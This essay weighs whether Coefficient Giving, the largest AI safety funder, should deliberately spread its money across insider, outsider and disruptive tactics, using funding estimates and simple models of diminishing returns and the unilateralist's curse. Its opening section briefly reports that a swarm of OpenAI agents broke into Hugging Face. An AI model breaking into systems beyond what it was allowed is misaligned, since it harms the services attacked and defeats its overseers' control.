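# Should a Dominant AI Safety Funder Deliberately Diversify Its Tactics?

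## The funder, the tactics and the question

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaker that directs more money to AI safety than any other organization. AI safety here means work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, such as people using it to build biological weapons or losing control of it. The field includes laboratory research, policy advice, lobbying and street protest, and a funder with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The question is whether a funder this large should deliberately support several kinds of tactics because they differ, or should support the kinds it judges best and help unify the field's efforts.

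Insider tactics depend on the cooperation of AI companies or officials. They include joint research, private advice, quiet lobbying, and safety tests for which a company opens up its systems. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models, and OpenAI called in two outside organizations to analyze the breach. One of them, Redwood Research, could do this work only because OpenAI let it in. Redwood is a nonprofit that received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

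Outsider tactics put lawful public pressure on companies or officials from outside, through campaigns, advertising, open criticism or marches with a permit. In a well-known example, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023 asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

Disruptive tactics are nonviolent outsider tactics that deliberately interrupt normal activity, such as blockades and civil disobedience. Members of Stop AI, a small activist group, have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and police have arrested some of them. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a tester with company access who publishes a damning result, but most grants clearly fit one category.

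### Where the money comes from

Rough public estimates from mid-2026 give the following picture of philanthropic spending on AI safety.

| Funder | What it is | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser, mainly for one couple | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
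| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process for the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| Lightcone Commons | Fund that started in 2026 | $0 | $20M |

Smaller funds add about $20 million a year. On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 percent of the total in 2025 and would supply about 56 percent in 2026.

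Every 2026 figure is a guess or a stated intention, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is also an estimate. Counting only published grants makes it too low, while including a fund that also pays for some work outside AI makes it too high. Longview's 2026 figure is double its half-year figure. The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving in 2026 looks high. Smith reported in September that the organization was on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that in July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. If most of the GiveWell money goes out this year, another billion for AI safety would leave little or nothing for farm animals, pandemics or housing. If the true AI safety figure is $500 million, Coefficient Giving's 2026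 share drops to about 39 percent, which is still clearly the largest.

The funder's share of total funding also understates how much individual groups depend on it. As of early 2025, many organizations in the field got around 80 percent of their budget from it. The field also has few grantmakers, with 30 to 60 worldwide according to Hazell (2026) in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*.

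Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff, and Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* reports that the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. From 2011 they worked with a project inside GiveWell to find things to fund, and that project became Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that Open Philanthropy operated for most of its history as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Its new name, Coefficient Giving, marked a turn toward serving many donors. The *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so roughly four-fifths still came from the couple.

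Formally, Coefficient Giving investigates and recommends grants, and separate entities pay for them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists among the payers a public charity, donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor recommends gifts over time), the Good Ventures Foundation and a political arm called the Coefficient Giving Action Fund. Tuna chairs the four-person board of the company that employs the grantmakers, and Moskovitz sits on it. "The funder" is two parties, the staff and the couple. The staff may judge that a tactic deserves money but the couple may not want to pay for it, as happened with several areas that Good Ventures left.

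### What the law lets a foundation buy

American tax law makes some tactics more expensive than others. A 501(c)(3) nonprofit can receive tax-deductible gifts but can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. Private foundations such as Good Ventures are 501(c)(3)s under extra restrictions. According to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*, a special tax applies when they try to influence legislation or a particular election, or when they make grants to most organizations other than public charities without taking on extra oversight duties. The IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research.

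The law therefore pushes a foundation toward research and policy papers, but it leaves other options open. When Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell in 2017, it became a limited liability company and gave up the tax deduction on its own running costs. Karnofsky (2017), in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that staff of a private foundation would have had less freedom to spend time on gifts to 501(c)(4)s, and that the new form could allow them to recommend political contributions. The couple can fund a lobbying group through the Action Fund or personally. A campaign that targets a company rather than legislation is not lobbying. Civil disobedience is harder to fund, since breaking the law is not a charitable purpose. Except in that case, legal limits are at most part of the reason Coefficient Giving passes over an outsider group.

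### The Anthropic money

All these proportions may soon be out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on November 19, 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and its founders and many of its staff have promised to give away much of their wealth. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the promises at the November 23 closing price. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion, into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Shares pledged by employees, together with the company's match, are worth about $70 billion more. The seven co-founders have separately pledged 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price, but the company's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

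Almost none of the money has arrived. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, the founders may have to wait until November, and the fund has no timetable. Early gifts from the company include $500,000 to a Bay Area food bank, two groups serving the poor and homeless, and a firefighters' toy program. The clearest exception for AI safety is $40 million this year to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, but Canelakes classes that as policy spending, not charity.

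In July, Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, debated how much AI money will be given away and how fast, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger put the philanthropic assets tied to Anthropic and OpenAI at perhaps $400 billion and thought spending 10 percent a year, or $40 billion, was "not a crazy assumption". Reich replied that the wealthy have historically given away 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would be $4 to $6 billion on the same assets, and that donor-advised funds could hold the money for a long time because they need not pay out anything in a given year. Berger's impression was that such funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Whichever of them is right, most of the money will go to other causes. But one percent of $40 billion is $400 million, which equals Coefficient Giving's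 total AI safety funding for 2025 by the estimates above.

Berger does not expect Coefficient Giving to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" in the new philanthropy, and guesses that the donors of well under half of the new money will defer to organizations like his. That seems a fair guess for AI safety as a whole from 2027 on, but it is much less clear for outsider and disruptive tactics. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said the Public Benefit Fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. The OpenAI Foundation controls the company that an outsider campaign would most likely target. Employees are free to give to anyone, and some may well fund their employer's critics, but it would be odd to plan on it.

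The new donors would also share a weakness. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Coefficient Giving is partly exposed to this too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though Pollard writes that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. "Dominant" therefore describes Coefficient Giving well in 2025 and fairly well in 2026. After that, it may still dominate funding for some tactics but not for the field as a whole.

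### Why size changes the question

A donor with $50,000 can look for something good that nobody is paying for, and pay for it. If the donor turns a group down, the group asks someone else, and if the donor is wrong, little is lost. None of this applies to a funder with most of the money.

When Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, turns down a proposal, it often in effect decides whether an approach will exist, even when its staff meant only that this proposal was a bit worse than the next one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, probably the best-known alternative for groups that Coefficient Giving turns down, expects to give about $30 million in total in 2026. It could rescue a few organizations that lost their main funder, but it could not sustain a whole line of work at the scale that Coefficient Giving can.

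A large funder's spending also changes how much good its next dollar does. Economists call the good done by one more dollar the marginal return, and it usually falls as an approach gets more money, because the best projects are funded first. A donor giving $50,000 won't notice, because the sum is too small to change the return much. A funder with hundreds of millions lowers the return on its favorite approach as it spends, and at some point the next dollar would do more good in its second favorite. The return may fall slowly. Coefficient Giving raised its grants for technical safety research from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and its staff judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. But the funder was assessing its own grants, and better AI models had made the research easier in the meantime, so this is limited evidence about the effect of another tripling.

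A dominant funder's grantees also share a reputation. Outsiders see them as part of one network, so a stunt by one grantee can embarrass another that is trying to talk to a senator. Spillover of this kind was one reason GiveWell and Open Philanthropy separated in 2017. Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy did more debatable work than GiveWell and that this should not damage GiveWell's reputation for being careful and uncontroversial. Grantees of the same funder cannot separate their brands as easily as those two organizations could, and this is perhaps the best reason for a large funder to avoid tactics that a small donor could readily support.

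### Which kind of diversity

People who argue about whether Coefficient Giving should "diversify" can mean different things. One is diversity of causes, such as funding work on malaria, farm animals and AI. Coefficient Giving has done this for over a decade, and it has no bearing on how to spend the AI budget. Another is diversity of funders, meaning more people with money and views of their own. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the research funder Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and supplies much of the money for AI safety) have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Counting funders can overstate this diversity. Lightcone Commons, for example, has its own row in the table above, but part of its first money comes from Moskovitz. A large funder can also create some of this diversity by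 letting other people choose grants, through regranting or the S-process.

Tactical diversification, the third thing and the one in dispute, means a single funder deliberately paying for insider, outsider and perhaps disruptive work because these approaches differ. Coefficient Giving's public statements come close to endorsing it. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that they test different theories of change and fund experts who disagree with them and with each other. Their examples are model evaluations, technical research, safety standards, think tanks, fellowships, journalism and public awareness. That is a real range of views and methods, but their list does not include pressure campaigns against companies or protest. Funding people with different views also doesn't guarantee different tactics, since two grantees can disagree about the risk of AI-made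 pathogens and both work by writing papers for officials.

The chief executive's letter contains two rules that can conflict. Berger writes that the organization takes "a diversified approach to AI giving, spreading our bets", and has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also defends what he calls the marginalist approach of funding any opportunity that clears the cost-effectiveness bar, whatever its strategy. He likes this rule partly because it guards against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees as subcontractors. But a marginalist judges each grant by itself. Suppose a protest group falls just short of the bar but would succeed exactly when the funder's work with companies fails. A marginalist would turn it down. A funder that deliberately diversifies its tactics might fund it, and would need to explain why a grant that looks worse by itself improves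 the whole set.

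## When splitting the money does better than backing the best tactic

In 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published a defense of funding more than its best guess, though it was about causes, not tactics. *Worldview Diversification*, by its co-founder Karnofsky, compared helping people with helping farm animals. GiveWell estimated that its top malaria charity saved a year of human life for about $100, and Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's should conclude that the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good, while someone who thinks hens don't suffer in a way that matters should conclude that they do none. Karnofsky called each such set of debatable beliefs a worldview and proposed putting significant money behind every worldview he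 found highly plausible.

The proposal applies only if the funder is so unsure which worldview is best that more thought might change its mind, and if the good done per dollar falls steeply as one worldview gets more money. Karnofsky roughly guessed that in areas such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. He thought the approach made sense for large funders, but not for an individual giving $100,000 a year or for anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest. Both conditions could also hold when a funder is choosing among tactics.

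### The argument for a single favorite

The economist Steven Landsburg (1997) had argued the opposite for ordinary donors in *Giving your all*. He said a donor who cares about the recipients should give everything to the worthiest charity. Suppose a donor plans to give first to CARE, which fights poverty, and then to the American Cancer Society. A stranger's gift to CARE would not convince the donor that poverty is taken care of and that it is time to move on to cancer, so the donor's own gift should not either. Landsburg suspected that people who split their giving often do it for their own satisfaction.

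*The one charity theorem* states this mathematically. A small donor's gifts hardly change any charity's situation, so the good they do is close to r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + …, where x₁ is the gift to the first charity and r₁ is the good done by its next dollar. Moving a dollar to the charity with the highest r always raises the sum, so the best plan puts every dollar there. A donor who is uncertain about the r's makes a best guess at each one and still gives everything to the charity with the highest.

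Karnofsky pointed out that a foundation whose grants achieve nothing suffers nothing comparable to the bankruptcy of an investor who loses everything. This weakens the common view that splitting grants is prudent in the way that splitting savings is. He wrote that Open Philanthropy aimed to be risk neutral, which means caring only about expected value, the average amount of good across possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Snowden (2019) likewise argued in *Should we give to more than one charity?* that people may be cautious about their own welfare but should maximize expected welfare when they choose for others.

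A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference can end up choosing a plainly worse gamble. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with 10 units of good on heads and 0 on tails. Grant A adds 10 units either way. Grant B adds 1 on heads and 21 on tails. The cautious donor picks A, which leaves the world with 20 or 10. B would have left it with 21 or 11, at the same odds. Greaves, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *On the desire to make a difference*, showed that this kind of caution violates stochastic dominance, the principle that rules out such choices, and that donors who all practice it can together produce a worse result. Some philosophers defend a preference for safer gambles, as *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?* notes. A funder who agrees with them has an extra reason to split its money, but a risk-neutral funder needs a different reason.

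A dominant funder can have a reason to split because its own spending lowers the returns (the r's), which Landsburg treats as fixed. Once its favorite tactic no longer has the highest r, the reasoning that favored concentrating favors switching. Snowden, too, held that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grantmaking institutions. Dickens (2016), in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?*, was unconvinced even for them, because he doubted that returns in the most promising causes fall so fast. He suggested that foundations find out by trial where returns start to fall. Dickens and Karnofsky mostly disagree about how fast returns fall as spending grows, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to split.

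### A worked example

In this invented example, a funder has 100 units of money and does not know which of two situations it is in. With probability 0.6, companies and officials will listen to experts, and only insider work can avert a disaster. With probability 0.4, they will act only under public pressure, and only outsider work can avert it. A tactic given x units succeeds with probability 0.03√x in the situation that suits it. Quadrupling the money from 25 to 100 units therefore only doubles that probability, from 15 to 30 percent.

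If the funder puts everything into insider work, its chance of success is 0.6 × 0.03 × √100 = 0.18, or 18 percent. Putting everything into outsider work gives 12 percent. If x units go to insiders and the rest to outsiders, the chance is

P = 0.6 × 0.03√x + 0.4 × 0.03√(100 − x).

At the best split, the next unit does equal good on either side. The slope of √x is 1/(2√x), so the condition is 0.6/√x = 0.4/√(100 − x). This gives √x = 1.5√(100 − x), and squaring gives x = 2.25(100 − x), so about 69 units go to insiders and 31 to outsiders. The insider money contributes 15.0 points and the outsider money 6.7, for a total of 21.6 percent (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

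Although the funder still thinks insider work is the better bet, giving nearly a third of the money to something else raises its chance of success by a fifth. The proportions don't have to be exact, since an even split gives 21.2 percent. The gain comes entirely from diminishing returns. If success rose in proportion to money, the same 69 to 31 split would give 16.2 percent, which is worse than backing insiders alone. The table repeats the calculation for other curves, each drawn so that 100 units still buy a 30 percent chance of success in the right situation.

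| What ten times the money buys | Best split, insider to outsider | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the success (no fall in returns) | 100 to 0 | 18.0% |
| 5.6 times | 84 to 16 | 18.8% |
| 3.2 times (the square root) | 69 to 31 | 21.6% |
| 2 times (Karnofsky's guess) | 64 to 36 | 24.6% |

If returns fall slowly, as Dickens expected, splitting the money gains less than one point, and a funder might reasonably not bother. Coefficient Giving's recent experience with technical safety research is closer to the top of the table than to Karnofsky's guess, but such research is only one kind of work. Returns to private advice probably fall faster, because a senator's office can use only so many briefings on the same bill.

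### When one tactic harms another

So far the two tactics have left each other alone. To allow for the damage that a protest can do to a fellow grantee's access, suppose that any outsider funding at all cuts the success of insider work by a fraction s. The 0.6 in the formula becomes 0.6(1 − s), and the best split now yields

P = 0.3 × √[(0.6(1 − s))² + 0.4²].

When s is zero, this gives the 21.6 percent from before. Splitting stops doing better when P falls to the 18 percent that insiders achieve alone. Dividing by 0.3 and squaring gives (0.6(1 − s))² + 0.16 = 0.36, so 0.6(1 − s) is the square root of 0.20, about 0.447. Then 1 − s is about 0.745, so splitting does better as long as outsider funding reduces the insiders' effectiveness by less than about 25 percent. With a reduction of 10 percent, the best split would still achieve 20.2 percent.

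That margin shrinks quickly as the funder grows more confident in insiders. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the threshold drops to about 10 percent. At 0.8 and 0.2 it is about 3 percent, so even a slight embarrassment would rule out the outsider grants. The funder therefore has to judge how confident it is in insider work before deciding how much spillover to tolerate.

The result also depends on whether the harm arrives all at once. Suppose instead that each unit of outsider money cuts insider effectiveness by half a percent. The best plan then gives outsiders about 12 units and still reaches 20 percent, because the funder can limit the damage by keeping the outsider program small. A policy report that annoys a company may do this gradual kind of harm. A blockade is more likely to do its harm all at once, since one grant is enough to connect the funder's name with it. Outsider pressure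 could also help insiders. If it made them 10 percent more effective, the best split would reach 23.2 percent. The sign and size of s are empirical questions, and researchers have tried to measure at least the part of the effect that comes through public opinion.

### Karnofsky's other reasons, applied to tactics

Causes seldom interfere with each other in this way. A failed campaign for hens does not make malaria nets work less well. This difference is the main difficulty in applying Karnofsky's case to tactics, and some of his other reasons apply better than others.

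One argument for splitting the money is that the funder's estimates may be wrong. *Worldview Diversification* gives an example in its footnotes with ten worldviews, the best of them five times as good as each of the other nine. If ten times the money does twice the good, spreading the money accomplishes 14 units of good and concentrating it accomplishes 10. Now suppose the estimates contain errors, so that one unknown worldview is really worth 1,000 units and another is worth nothing. Spreading then accomplishes at least 1,008 units, while concentrating accomplishes about 208 on average. This advantage also depends on diminishing returns. With constant returns, concentrating would come out slightly ahead, at 1,040 units to about 1,011. Karnofsky also limited the argument to options of roughly similar value. Tactics may meet that condition more easily than causes do, since comparing them doesn't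 require weighing animals' welfare against people's. But a badly chosen tactic can do harm, whereas the worst worldview in the example is worth nothing.

Karnofsky also argued from fairness, imagining people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that a very rich member should put some money into everyone's favorite cause, until returns fall off. On his assumptions, the rich member gives up at most half of what could have been achieved, and everyone else gains far more. His later *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2018) describes a scheme that divides capital into "buckets", one for each worldview. The scheme takes into account such agreements, how much credence each worldview deserves, and how much is at stake if it is right.

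Very little of this applies to tactics. A researcher who advises OpenAI and an activist who blocks its doors may want exactly the same thing but disagree about what works. That is a factual question, and fairness is a poor way to settle it. The agreement also assumes that other people's favorites are at worst a waste of money, so a lobbyist who believes that blockades ruin the lobbying would not sign it. Some people think it wrong to help AI companies at all, and others think it wrong to break the law, but these disagreements of principle are a small part of the dispute.

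Option value carries over much better. Karnofsky wanted staff and grantees in several fields so that Open Philanthropy could expand quickly if its views changed. A funder that decided in 2027 that officials respond only to pressure could not fund an experienced campaign group that year if none existed. Keeping that option open need not cost much. Karnofsky found a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three others following it closely enough to give informed feedback, and rapidly falling benefits after that. One grantmaker who knows campaigning well would be a small expense for Coefficient Giving. They would also be useful to the outside donors it now advises, some of whom will want to fund campaigns.

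In practice, Open Philanthropy also used different bars, funding "reasonably strong" opportunities in causes that seemed particularly promising or neglected and looking more for very strong ones elsewhere. Applying the same approach to tactics would mean a lower bar for outsider work wherever almost nobody else funds it. That is a substantive concession, and it is hard to reconcile with Berger's single cost-effectiveness bar for every grant.

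Two of the benefits Karnofsky listed weaken or even reverse when a funder diversifies across tactics instead of causes. He thought a broad set of causes helped reporters and other casual observers understand the organization's motives. A funder that supports both a company's research partners and the protesters blocking its doors would be harder to understand. He also hoped that ten very different causes would produce a hit or two, which would give some evidence about the funder's judgment. Ten tactics aimed at one disaster give much weaker evidence, because they share one final outcome and all ten groups can claim credit if it is good.

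### What small grants can teach

A funder that does not know which situation it is in can also pay to find out. In the worked example, a funder that knew would put all its money into the right tactic and succeed 30 percent of the time. That is 8.4 points better than the best split, so knowing is worth up to that much, more than twice what splitting gained. If the funder spends 10 units on trials that reveal the answer but achieve nothing else, the remaining 90 units give a 0.03 × √90, or 28.5 percent, chance of success. If the trials use 48 units, the remaining 52 give 21.6 percent, which is no better than splitting the money at the start.

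A funder never learns the whole answer from a real trial, and how much it learns depends on the work. *Regranting in 2026* describes two grants from July 2023: $2,500 to Neuronpedia, its first funding, and $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher. Bloom used the money to release a software library, and he and Neuronpedia later collaborated on tools that are now widely used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. People who favor such grants picked these examples, so they provide little evidence about the usual rate of success. But they do show how a funder could judge such work early, by checking whether other researchers use the tools.

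Pressure campaigns are harder to evaluate. If a company changes a policy after six months of protests, the cause may have been its lawyers, its staff or a competitor. If nothing changes, the organizers can say that they influenced the debate, and they may be right. A funder who sees what a dozen protesters achieve outside an office also learns little about what ten thousand would achieve.

Funders are also poor at acting on bad news. According to *Most donors get risk wrong*, donors get no signal without robust monitoring, and they keep paying for failing grants because failure is embarrassing to explain. A funder therefore learns from a trial grant to an outsider group only if it decides beforehand what it will look for and by when. It might check whether a company answers a specific demand within a year, or whether opinion moves in the districts where a group campaigned but not in similar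 ones. Without such a plan, the grant may still be a good one, but it should not count as research. In 2016 Karnofsky could write about what might look best ten years later, but a funder that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years has time for perhaps one or two rounds of trials.

### "Uncorrelated bets"

Another argument for splitting the money is that if grants depend on different assumptions, one mistake won't make them all fail. Such grants are called uncorrelated bets, a term borrowed from finance. *Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical stock that each year has a 95 percent chance of multiplying an investor's money by ten and a 5 percent chance of wiping it out. The average return is very high, but someone who puts everything into the stock every year has only about a 0.6 percent chance of having any money left after a century.

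The example works because the investor reinvests the winnings each year. As one commenter replied, most grants return no money to reinvest, so the option with the highest expected value is still the best choice. Others answered that people and reputation do compound. That is a fair point about a dominant funder, because a scandal would affect all its later grants, but it is at least as good a reason to avoid disruptive groups as to fund them. Another commenter offered two better reasons for funding work that is not yet the best option. An unfunded group may close before the funder learns that it was needed, and a funder that never pays for a kind of work discourages people from founding groups to do it.

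The prospect of the Anthropic money revived the idea in 2026. In April, Austin Chen's *Manifund Essay Prize* (2026) offered prizes for essays on how to manage a "coming torrent of funding". Leicht gives the fullest political version in *The Flood*, calling for "a roster of uncorrelated bets" among the groups that lobby and spend on elections in Washington. He thinks AI safety money there flows through a handful of organizations with one strategy and one set of allies, and that new donors will either overfund that strategy or give nothing.

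It makes mathematical sense to prefer grants with low correlation when one success is enough, as it may be with preventing a disaster. Suppose a funder's existing insider grants have a 20 percent chance of averting the disaster. Another insider grant would also have a 20 percent chance by itself, but it would succeed only in the same circumstances, so the total would stay at 20 percent. A protest group has a 15 percent chance, and only in circumstances where the insiders fail, so funding it would raise the total to 35 percent. A funder that diversifies on purpose could justify the protest grant on that basis. So could a funder that carefully judges each grant by what it adds to the others, without aiming for diversity. But when every success adds its own separate benefit, as with bed nets, correlation has no effect on expected value.

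Leicht also relies on diminishing returns. He argues that a well-funded group can get politicians to care about AI safety by finding a message that suits their political camp, but that further money then goes into expensive campaigns to get them elected, where it achieves little. His main evidence is one New York primary in which $19 million failed to elect a safety champion. His claim is plausible, but one defeat is weak evidence of how returns change across all levels of spending.

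Leicht also argues that concentrated money provokes organized opposition, and that opponents would find it harder to attack AI safety if it had supporters in every political camp. In the terms of the worked example, he claims that s is negative, at least for political groups that differ in party and message. He may be right, but this is a prediction about how opponents will behave rather than a mathematical result. Some advocates of uncorrelated bets go further and want the set of grants that survives the widest range of futures, even if its typical return is lower. A risk-neutral funder maximizes expected value, so it has no reason to adopt this goal.

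Leicht takes seriously the opposing argument that only a single well-funded coalition can win. Mathematically, this means success rises faster than spending, so a campaign achieves little until it is large. If success in the worked example rose with the square of the money, the 69 to 31 split would give 9.8 percent, while backing insiders alone would still give 18 percent. Winning a vote in Congress may well work this way, because 45 senators can't pass a bill, but persuading individual politicians to take an interest probably doesn't. So a funder could sensibly spread its money while the field is still looking for messages and allies, and concentrate it when a particular bill comes to a vote.

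Leicht writes mostly about many donors, and his argument is weaker for a single funder. A single funder's grants all carry its name, rely on its staff's judgment and depend on its willingness to keep paying, however different the grantees are. Leicht hopes that open disagreement between groups will make AI safety money look less like an influence campaign, but it will look more like one if reporters find that the same foundation pays all sides. He also warns that good political operatives do not take tactical instructions from funders, and he considers the loss of control worth it. The loss is worse for a dominant funder than for others, since the public will hold it responsible for decisions it did not make.

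Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, admitted in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on its view that better AI models were raising the returns to technical safety research. It was glad that another fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some of that work in the meantime. People with their own money and judgment made up for part of the delay, and a wider mix of tactics inside Open Philanthropy might not have done so. But having more independent funders also raises the chance that one of them will fund something harmful.

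### The two-to-five-times estimate

The same statement contains the most direct evidence about whether Coefficient Giving's spending is unbalanced. Open Philanthropy wrote that it could typically recommend opportunities to outside donors that were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants that Good Ventures still pays for.

At the best split in the worked example, the next unit did equal good on both sides, so the ratio was 1. A ratio of 2 in favor of outsiders corresponds to a split of 90 to 10, and a ratio of 5 to about 98 to 2. The funder's chance of success would be 20.9 percent at the first of these splits and 19.4 percent at the second, compared with 21.6 percent at the best split. If the estimate described tactics, Coefficient Giving would be giving the neglected ones between a third and a twentieth of what they should get. Its overall chance of success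 would fall, but by less than one might expect from the ratio.

However, the estimate does not describe tactics, and only some of the statement's four reasons for the gap concern the mix of tactics. Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, and the only example given is conservative groups working on AI policy, many of which would use insider tactics. Open Philanthropy also thought its blind spots were probably causing it to miss good opportunities, and some of those could be tactical. It believed the whole field had too little money, with philanthropists spending about 20 times as much on climate change. If known AI safety opportunities are still so short of money, returns on the favored tactics have not fallen far, which weakens the case for splitting the money.

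The remaining reason is that the funder's identity matters. A right-of-center group gains credibility from right-of-center donors, and a group working on European policy gains it from European ones. Good Ventures cannot provide this credibility by making the grant itself. Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from someone else can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on something else, so the match adds only the difference in value between the two uses. If Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit of good and a dollar to the grantee does v, the outside dollar adds v directly and v − 1 through the match, or 2v − 1 in all. The outside dollar therefore does twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar when v is 1.5, and the match adds nothing when v is 1.

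Some of the gap also reflects Good Ventures' limits. *An update from Good Ventures* reports that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for grants that might draw on the foundation's limited bandwidth, so it expected other funders' marginal opportunities to "look stronger". That bandwidth includes both the couple's money and their willingness to answer for a grant. This part of the gap may persist even if the staff understand the returns well.

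Open Philanthropy published neither its method for the estimate nor a list of the grants behind it, and it was addressing people whose money it hoped to attract. Advisers presumably show a new donor the best of what Good Ventures has passed over, so the ratio compares some of the strongest unfunded grants with the weakest funded ones. It gives little indication of how many such grants there are. If $20 million would fund them all, they would make almost no difference to a budget of several hundred million. Outsiders would learn much more from a breakdown by tactic, especially if it marked which of the grants would still be 2 to 5 times as good if Good Ventures paid for them.

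## The unilateralist's curse and rejected grants that others fund

More funders would catch some of the good grants that Good Ventures misses, but they would also pay for some projects that everyone else had wisely left alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) formalized this worry in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England in 1859, partly for hunting. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. The rabbits' descendants ruined huge areas of farmland.

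The unilateralist's curse is that a harmful action becomes more likely as more well-meaning actors can each take it on their own judgment. This can happen even if none of them is especially rash. Their estimates of a project's value differ by chance, and when any one of them can go ahead alone, the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides whether the project happens.

### One project, five funders

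Bostrom and colleagues suppose that N actors are considering the same project, whose true value V doesn't depend on who carries it out. Each actor estimates V with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If each actor has a chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A single funder approves the project only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. With five funders, the project stays unfunded only if all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.84 to the fifth power, or 42 percent, so somebody funds it 58 percent of the time.

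The same arithmetic applies in reverse if any of the five can veto a project, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Suppose the project is worth +1 and each of the five has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. At least one of them will then block it 58 percent of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Good project (+1) goes ahead |
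|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 97% |
| All five, each with a veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Five independent funders almost never miss a good project, because all five would have to misjudge it. A majority vote funds nearly as many good projects and far fewer harmful ones, but all five must examine every proposal, and their errors must be independent.

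### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel out the group's tendency to act too often. Someone who could spoil a project alone should likewise become less willing to spoil it. They describe three ways to follow the principle.

One remedy is for funders to share evidence before deciding. If the five funders averaged their estimates, they would approve the harmful project only about 1 percent of the time. But sharing takes time and may not settle the disagreement. Sometimes the disagreement is about whether to share the information at all, as with a dangerous scientific result.

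Actors who can't talk to each other can instead raise their own bar for acting. Each asks whether the project would still look good if its own estimate were the most optimistic in the group, because only then does its decision to act change the outcome. If the true values of projects also have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best bar is an estimate of 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. When four funders use a bar of 1, the chance that someone funds the −1 project falls from 50 to 9 percent, while the +1 project still gets funded 94 percent of the time. This is a good tradeoff, but a real funder seldom knows how many others are considering the same proposal, and nobody measures the value of projects such as protests on this scale.

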